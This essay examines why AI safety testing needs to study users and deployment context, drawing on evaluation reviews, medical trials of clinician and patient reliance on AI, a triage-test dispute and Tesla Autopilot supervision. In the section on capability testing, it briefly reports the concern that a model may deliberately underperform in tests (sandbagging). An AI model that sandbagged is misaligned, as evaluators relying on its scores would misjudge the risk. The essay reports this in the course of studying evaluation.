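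Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, but their reasoning also applies to misuse, because there too the outcome depends on what people do with an output. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much the context of use can matter. They tested the models behind several chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the ChatGPT and Claude models had the same failure rate, with 12.5% of responses falling below the study's standard for a good reply. When Yu and colleagues weighted the results by severity and by estimates of how many teenagers use each product, the potential harm was about 14 times as great for ChatGPT, because many more teenagers use it. They present these figures as illustrations based on assumed usage, and they did not observe actual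 harm.

### What evaluators have been testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes sorting tests of generative AI into three layers, each taking in more of the system's surroundings. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people using the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

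Their main example is misinformation. A capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends partly on who they are and on whether the product labels its content as synthetic, so evaluators have to study readers too. Whether the public then loses trust in the news depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. For the triage tool, evaluators would examine how often it sorts patients correctly, how often nurses catch its mistakes, and whether the hospital starts staffing the department with fewer nurses. The layers overlap, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient" for a comprehensive assessment of safety.

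They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), which announced the work, put 85.6% of these evaluations in the capability layer, 9.1% in human interaction and 5.3% in systemic impact. People sometimes swap the last two figures when quoting them, as on a page by CREST, a British centre for security research, but the announcement is closer to the source and so more likely to be right. In either version, about one evaluation in seven covered human interaction or systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 to mid-December 2023 and found the same concentration on models.

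Later reviews classify tests differently, so their figures are not directly comparable with these percentages. Rismani and colleagues examined 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, drawn from literature collected up to February 2024. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output, with some measures counted in more than one category. Among the measures of fairness, the subject of Selbst and colleagues' warning five years earlier, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% used single exchanges with a model, although real users often hold long conversations, and that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance.

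The newest and largest count, Wang's *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), suggests that tests are changing, though not quite in the direction Weidinger and colleagues wanted. It covers 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests of language models. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share with interactive tests rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. But Wang counts a test as interactive if the feedback depends on what the system does, even if no user takes part, as when a coding agent revises a website after an automated browser check. Over the same period, the share of papers in which people directly judged the results fell from 9.8% to 4.7%, while the share that used language models as judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. A language model also assigned Wang's labels, and Wang checked whether papers belonged in the collection but not how accurate the labels were.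 Small differences therefore mean little, but the threefold rise in interactive tests is probably real.

These reviews all count published methods. They don't show how often anyone uses a method or what companies test in private, and one good trial with nurses may be more useful than fifty benchmarks. The argument from context holds even if the counts are inexact, because it depends only on the fact that a typical model test has no users, or has imaginary ones who all behave alike. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises current methods for being static and for assuming that every user has the same experience.

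### A system that cannot do the task

The simplest of several good arguments for model testing is that nobody can misuse a system for something it cannot do. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 can help with harmful tasks, such as weapon design, that were beyond GPT-2, a much older model. A model's capabilities therefore limit how people can deliberately misuse it. If testers establish that a model is useless for making weapons, they can skip the long, difficult work of studying terrorists.

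A model's capabilities set a ceiling on how much it can help someone misuse it, which is the best reason to test models first. But a test can underestimate that ceiling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which users can get more out of a model than a standard benchmark does. They can connect it to other tools, train it further on specialised material, give it more computing time or practise with it. The paper also warns that a model may deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Below the ceiling, a capability score is a poor guide to how much misuse to expect. Many models can write a convincing phishing email, but the number of victims depends on attackers and email filters.

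A system's low capability does not cap the harm from careless misuse and can increase it, because people often come to harm by relying on a system for something it cannot do. A chatbot that never recognises a heart attack is more dangerous to a woman with chest pain than one that usually does, if she trusts both equally.

### Models released without a known use

A developer of a general-purpose model can object that testing in context is impossible before release, because customers will use the model in hospitals, banks and schools the developer has never heard of. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a review of how developers and outsiders report on the social effects of such models, accepts this difficulty. It leaves out tests of finished applications partly because these require knowledge that developers of the underlying models often lack.

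The objection shows that the model developer cannot do all the testing, but others can often do the rest. Weidinger and Isaac propose that model developers take the main responsibility for evaluating capability, application developers for human interaction, and outside parties such as public bodies for systemic impact. A company that builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model knows its users will be nurses and can watch some of them use it. An AI company that offers its own chatbot directly to the public is also the application developer, so it has the main responsibility for evaluating human interaction too.

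Reuel and colleagues also find that the original developer can examine many properties of a model without a particular use in mind, including whether it leaks personal data from its training material, whether it produces hate speech and how much energy it uses. They place effects on trust and inequality on a different level because these depend on deployment.

After release, developers can learn how people use a model. Yu and colleagues show what this adds with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of harmful test requests about self-harm and a similar share, 95.1%, of those involving hate or toxicity. They then multiplied the share of requests the model did not refuse by how common each subject was in a collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 1 query in 100,000 would lead to a harmful answer on self-harm, and about 7 in 100,000 to one involving hate or toxicity.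 The method assumes that the model treats real requests as it treats test requests, which may be wrong, but it uses evidence about users that refusal scores don't include.

### Studies that take months

The most practical objection to experiments with people is that they are slow. Vaccaro and colleagues, who strongly favour such experiments, admit that these can take months to plan, run and analyse, while the leading models advance from week to week. A hospital that waits for a trial of this year's model may get the results after the supplier has replaced it.

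The experiments are slow partly because they need several groups. To measure how much a model helps people do harm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Researchers need the first group to tell what the model adds, and the second to tell whether users improve on the model's work, pass it on unchanged or make it worse. An Oxford trial of chatbot users made a similar comparison for a harmless task, getting medical advice.

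Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past experiments to fit a formula that predicts, from a model's scores on several public benchmarks, how much the model adds to people's ability to do harm. Researchers would run the benchmarks on each new version, but repeat the human trial only as an occasional spot check or when the forecast crossed a set limit. Model tests would then have a larger role, as substitutes for repeating trials that researchers have already run.

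The plan is sensible, but there is little data yet to fit the formula to. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves report small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods in existing experiments on harmful uses. The formula would also fail whenever two models with similar scores affected their users differently, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites evidence that this happens.

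A better answer to the objection is that some findings about people still hold after the model changes. If an observer finds that nurses skip the measurements because thirty patients are waiting, a new version of the software will not make that finding obsolete, and the hospital can act on it without another trial.

Experiments with people also hold conditions fixed, which is a weakness. The results of a trial with rested volunteers and invented patients may not hold for a hospital's night shift. Researchers who study deliberate misuse cannot ask participants to build real weapons, so they use safe substitute tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues concede that performance on these tasks does not always predict performance on the real ones. The argument from context therefore also applies to human studies, but less strongly, because they measure some of what users do.

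### Harms too grave to wait for

For the worst harms, waiting for evidence about users may be reckless. If a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, one successful user could kill a vast number of people. A developer who learned this from a capability test would be right to withhold or restrict the model without first finding out how many users wanted to make such a virus.

Vaccaro and colleagues divide how well people perform with the model by how well they perform without it, so a result of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the divisor is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But a small trial can produce a zero by chance. If one in fifty novices would succeed unaided, a control group of twenty has about a two in three chance of containing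 no successes.

The objection is therefore right as a rule for decisions, because capability can be reason enough to act when the possible harm is extreme. This does not mean that the capability test has measured the risk, and the developer still has to choose what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, since most of the questions involved are ordinary ones about biology. To judge whether a narrower restriction would be enough, the developer has to consider who the attackers are and what help they could get elsewhere. Frameworks that break malicious use into stages are designed for this purpose.

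### Models that ask back or refuse

A better model might also prevent misuse by itself. A chatbot could ask the woman with chest pain whether the pain has spread to her arm, and a diagnostic tool for adults could reject a child's scan. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful.

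Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same class. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. To block such images, a model would have to refuse all nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that restriction acceptable, but not a refusal to write any emails.

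How well a model's questions or refusals prevent misuse depends on the user's motives. A worried patient has good reason to answer truthfully, so models that ask good questions could prevent much careless misuse. But a fraudster who wants help with an email will say it is for a marketing campaign. Providers have a better chance of catching him with a safeguard outside the model, which examines the hundreds of requests his account has made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be much easier than judging each request alone.

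Even with honest users, someone has to test whether the chatbot's questions help. Patients may misunderstand a question, or tire of being asked and switch to another product. Benchmarks made of single exchanges cannot detect these problems.

### How much a model test can settle

Model tests are still necessary despite these objections, because an evaluator can't estimate the risk of any kind of misuse without knowing both what a system can do and how often it fails. How far the tests are enough on their own depends on the kind of misuse.

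Tests of the model alone come closest to being enough when the output is itself the harm, as with child sexual abuse material. The main question then is whether users can get the system to produce it, and testers can find that out by trying hard. Tests can also rule out deliberate misuse that needs a rare ability, if testers give the model the tools and practice a determined attacker would have. They help little when the misuse needs only an ordinary ability, such as writing an email.

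When a model is used outside its intended scope, the original test result may be nearly worthless, but testing the model on the new task can still be very informative and is often easy to do. For example, an employer who wants to choose staff by their credit scores could first check whether those scores predict anything about the performance of existing employees. If they don't, there is no need to study how recruiters interpret them.

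The harm from over-reliance depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often people catch its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor leave reliance on flawed legal and medical advice outside their argument, and say that to understand such harms "studying models makes sense". They are right, since the error rate determines how often trust will be misplaced, but the people using the model matter too. Suppose the triage tool makes 10 wrong suggestions in every 100. Nurses with time to check catch 8 of them, so 2 get through, while rushed nurses in the crowded hospital catch only 2, so 8 get through. If the crowded hospital buys a new model that makes half as many errors and its nurses still catch one in five, 4 wrong suggestions in every 100 will get through. That is twice as many as in the hospital where nurses use the older model but have time to check.

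## Over-reliance and failed communication in health care

The triage nurses in that example caught a fixed share of the tool's errors. Finding that share in a real hospital requires watching people use the tool. Medical researchers have done this with radiologists, kidney specialists, clinic staff in Kenya and members of the public. They found that people often follow wrong advice but also ignore a surprising amount of right advice, and that patients often leave out information a chatbot needs.

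### How to measure reliance

Joint performance is how well a person and a system do together, as opposed to how well either does alone. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. The doctor who uses it rejects 20% of its right answers and accepts 50% of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is:

(share of advice that is right × share of right advice accepted) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected) = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 77%

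The doctor and the model together do worse than the model alone, although the doctor catches half of the model's errors. To beat the model while still catching half, she would have to reject fewer than one in eighteen of its right answers. She does more harm by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones, at least if all errors are equally bad, because right answers are so common.

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct advice that they reject. They also use the term automation bias, which Sánchez (2026) defines in *Augmentation or erosion?* as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Human-factors researchers first described this bias in aviation.

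A doctor may reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system without its help, so counting every shared error as over-reliance can overstate the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses for every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in consultations chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the suggestion than the full 55.8%, though in so small a study it could be due to chance.

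### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

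Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures describe behavior under test conditions and shouldn't be used to estimate how many cancers radiologists miss because of AI. Real products are wrong much less often than the simulated one, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also don't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones.

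A smaller eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. A missing prompt can apparently mislead a reader as much as a wrong one. However, the researchers had included a disproportionate number of AI errors in the test set, so this result too shows that readers can be misled, not how they typically perform.

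If radiologists behaved this way in routine screening, and the AI missed many cancers, more women would be diagnosed between screening rounds. The Swedish MASAI trial tested for this among almost 106,000 women. Sánchez reports 1.55 cancers diagnosed between rounds per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some radiologists in the trial may well have followed wrong prompts, but any resulting harm to detection was smaller than the benefit. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

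Over-reliance on AI might also make doctors perform worse when they work without it. In four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI during the three months before AI came into routine use. In the three months after, the rate for colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as only an early warning, because the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

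### Clinic staff who ignored sound advice

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 of these officers, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. The model automatically commented on the officers' notes, and they were free to ignore its comments. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

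Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The raw rate was slightly higher with AI, but the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The AI may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

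Officers with AI did write better notes, and reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. One reason patients' recovery didn't clearly improve may be that treatment seldom failed in either group. Another is how officers handled the model's most serious warnings, the red alerts, which flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions clinically unjustified.

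Most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been under-reliance. Even if all 82 alerts with neutral or unsafe advice and all 195 alerts that officers followed fully had ended in unjustified decisions, at least 439 would remain in which an officer did not fully follow sound advice. This figure needs some caution, because a red alert by definition marks a case where the model's output conflicted with the officer's judgment, and the officer may have known things about the patient that were not in the record. Still, an evaluator who looked only for blind trust in these clinics would have missed the main problem.

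Accepting more of a model's advice is not always better, though, because health workers may not be able to tell which advice to accept. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients after reading a model's feedback. But they were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that matched an on-site physician's decisions than recommendations that didn't.

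### Trials in which AI helped doctors

Several recent trials report that doctors diagnose better with a language model. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first on their own and then again after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. The scores measure somewhat different things, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

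| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Other groups gained as well. The Spanish family doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors in Pakistan whom researchers at the university LUMS had first trained to use AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. Medical students gained the most of these three groups. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, meta-analyses from 2026 also find that clinicians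 do better on average with a language model, though the effect varies a lot and journals may be publishing favourable trials more readily.

The measured benefit of a language model depends heavily on what the comparison group was allowed to use. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, where access to GPT-4 made almost no difference, the doctors without it could use their usual reference works. Bentegeac and colleagues gave their comparison group no such resources, and Cusacovich and colleagues forbade outside aids. These last two studies show that a language model is better than no aid, but not that it is better than a search engine and a textbook.

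In every row of the table, the doctors with AI scored below the AI alone. Bentegeac and colleagues can partly explain this because they recorded each doctor's answer before and after the advice. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so doctors may have accepted wrong advice more often than one time in 69.

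The results also suggest a kind of over-reliance that neither count would measure. Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The difference may be due to chance, or the doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

Doctors influence the models too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of language models on 61 published hospital cases, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some of the strongest models barely changed. A doctor who gives a weaker model her own diagnosis and asks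 for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis back, and she will probably take the agreement as confirmation.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike doctors, mostly lack the training to judge a model's suggestions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of illness at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. They asked participants what they would do in the patient's place and which conditions they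 had in mind. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. (If the users' success rate were one third, the control group's would be about 47%.) The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

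The transcripts show that in conversation with a user, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, because users often hadn't told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, then added symptoms later in 7 of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details, including where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

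The second loss came after the model had answered. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than at random. Calling this under-reliance would be misleading, because a layperson offered two explanations has little basis for choosing between them. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

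The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours naming more conditions. A model answering alone may have named more than the users' average of 1.33. But the scoring can't explain why people with a search engine did better than people with a chatbot.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on MedQA while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real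 people, and the scenarios that were easy for them were no easier for humans. Their choices about what to do next only weakly predicted people's choices. A company relying on either test would have approved a product that helped its users no more than a web search.

### What newer chatbots change

The experiment took place in 2024, and its models were old by the time the results appeared. The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too. A better model could help with the second loss by giving one well-explained answer instead of two competing ones. The first loss is harder to fix with knowledge alone, because a patient may need to be asked about a symptom before a model can use it to diagnose gallstones.

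Doctors are trained to ask patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis the doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Asking questions seems to matter for chatbots too. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Google's health app with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had minimal instructions for one group and was guided for the other to gather the patient's background first and then work through a fixed series of steps. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the guided conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the others.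 Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% of the guided group and 57.0% of the other group felt prepared.

Different instructions clearly changed what users got out of the same model. The trial leaves Bean and colleagues' main question open, however, because every participant had a chatbot and nobody had to decide whether to call an ambulance. The patients' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', which is a reason not to judge such products by user satisfaction.

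### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's health service judges urgency. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. For clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

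These 64 answers came from only four texts about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. The 52% error rate therefore applies to two difficult illnesses and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

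In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test's format produced part of the failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the answer to include one of four letters and forbidden clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four emergency texts to six other models. In the original format, 17% of the answers rated the urgency too low. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the figure rose to 50%. With the rewritten cases and a forced letter, it was 21%.

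These results complicate both sides' arguments. An earlier version of the reply argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this does not hold in general. They also examined the free replies. All those counted as errors had been scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", but they typically told the patient to seek care the same day, or to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. Much of the measured failure depends on how a scorer reduces such a reply to one letter.

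Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 52% should not be quoted as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But they did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and in every format their models also underrated the urgency of the asthma case without test results. The remaining dispute about that case is medical. The clinician who audited their results thought that a patient who can still speak in full sentences need not go straight to the emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians thought the patient should.

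A conditional answer also leaves the last step of the triage to the patient. "Go to hospital if your blood sugar is high" is good advice for someone who owns a meter, uses it and understands the reading. Whether patients do this affects the joint performance of patient and chatbot, which neither study could measure because neither included patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot can ask questions and get answers before anyone scores its advice.

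The reply does not affect another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. A patient in one case said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants of that case, but in none of the 16 when the text also included normal laboratory results. The banner is part of the product, so testing the underlying model could not have revealed the fault. Newer models still misjudge urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three rated some acute cases as less urgent than they were.

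### Whether "misuse" is the right word

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first among the health technology hazards of 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that these products are neither validated for health care nor regulated as medical devices. In one ECRI test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could burn the patient. ECRI chooses its topics from incident investigations, reports and device tests, so the ranking is an expert judgement about priorities rather than a count of injuries.

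The word "misuse" fits some of what ECRI describes. A surgical nurse who relies on a general chatbot for electrode placement, even though the device has a manual, is using the chatbot outside its scope. The word fits patients' questions much less well. ECRI cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Like the woman with chest pain, people who ask ChatGPT about their health are doing what its maker invites them to do. If they come to harm, the fault may lie in the answer or in the conversation that led to it.

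Recent lawsuits depend on this distinction. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. A Seattle family alleges that dangerous advice from ChatGPT contributed to the death of a woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication. Neither complaint describes a user doing anything strange. Changing medication without asking a doctor is risky, and a physician quoted in the same article warns against it, but it is also one of the most predictable things a patient with a chatbot might do.

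Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford study, told The Star that users should not necessarily have to craft the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. ECRI puts more of the burden on users, advising them always to verify a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source. That is reasonable advice for a nurse with colleagues nearby. But ECRI also expects more patients to turn to chatbots as health care becomes more expensive and clinics close, and many of them will do so because they have no one else to ask.

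## Drivers who stop supervising the car

Manufacturers of partly automated cars rely on drivers to watch the road and check what the car is doing, but some drivers stop watching. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance. About two dozen people died in those crashes.

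### What the car leaves to the driver

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system continuously steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible for driving and must keep watching the road. The system monitors the road only at Level 3 and above. At Level 3, it does so under limited conditions and may prompt the driver to take over.

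Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system with two parts: one holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, and the other, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane. Autosteer's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for, was highways with a central divider and clear lane markings. The 2016 owner's manual told drivers not to use it on city streets or near cyclists and pedestrians, but as NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) records, the car let them switch it on anywhere. A driver who uses Autosteer in a city is using it out of scope, and one who reads messages while it steers along a highway is over-relying on it.

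Usage controls are features that limit where or how someone can use a system, or check that the user is doing what the system requires of them. In a car, they include sensors in the steering wheel, a camera that follows the driver's eyes, map-based limits that block the system on unsuitable roads (geofencing), and a lockout after repeated inattention. At first, Autopilot relied mainly on a steering wheel sensor that measured the slight turning force of the driver's hands. If it detected no hands for a while, it showed a visual warning. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a stronger one 10 seconds later, and after another 5 seconds the car began to slow down. From September 2016, a driver who kept ignoring the warnings got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

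Hands on the wheel are only indirect evidence of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The sensor was also easy to fool. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes owners trading tricks such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

### Why a better car may get a less attentive driver

A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes has a good reason to watch it. If the car then goes for weeks without needing a correction, watching the road starts to feel pointless, and the phone becomes more tempting. The radiologists who showed automation bias at least had a suggestion to assess, whereas a driver has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake when it has given no sign of trouble.

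Suppose a car meets 10 situations it can't handle in every 100,000 miles, and crashes if its driver is looking away. If drivers are looking away in one of every 20 of these situations, there is one crash every 200,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software so that the car meets only 2 such situations in every 100,000 miles. If drivers watch as carefully as before, crashes fall by four fifths. But if they now look away half the time, there is one crash every 100,000 miles, twice as many as with the worse software. In this example, the improvement makes driving safer only if drivers are looking away in fewer than a quarter of those situations.

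The real figures are much less certain. NHTSA's 2017 report cites a General Motors study in which drivers whose cars centred perfectly in the lane may have taken slightly more long glances away from the road than drivers whose cars centred imperfectly. This small difference supports the idea that drivers supervise less when the car performs better. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) compared Autopilot with rival systems and concluded that it invited greater confidence because it was easy to switch on and had more control authority (roughly, how much of the driving it can take over). Neither document follows the same drivers as their car's software improves, which would be the most direct test.

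### The investigation that found no defect

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove into a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The day was clear. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered.

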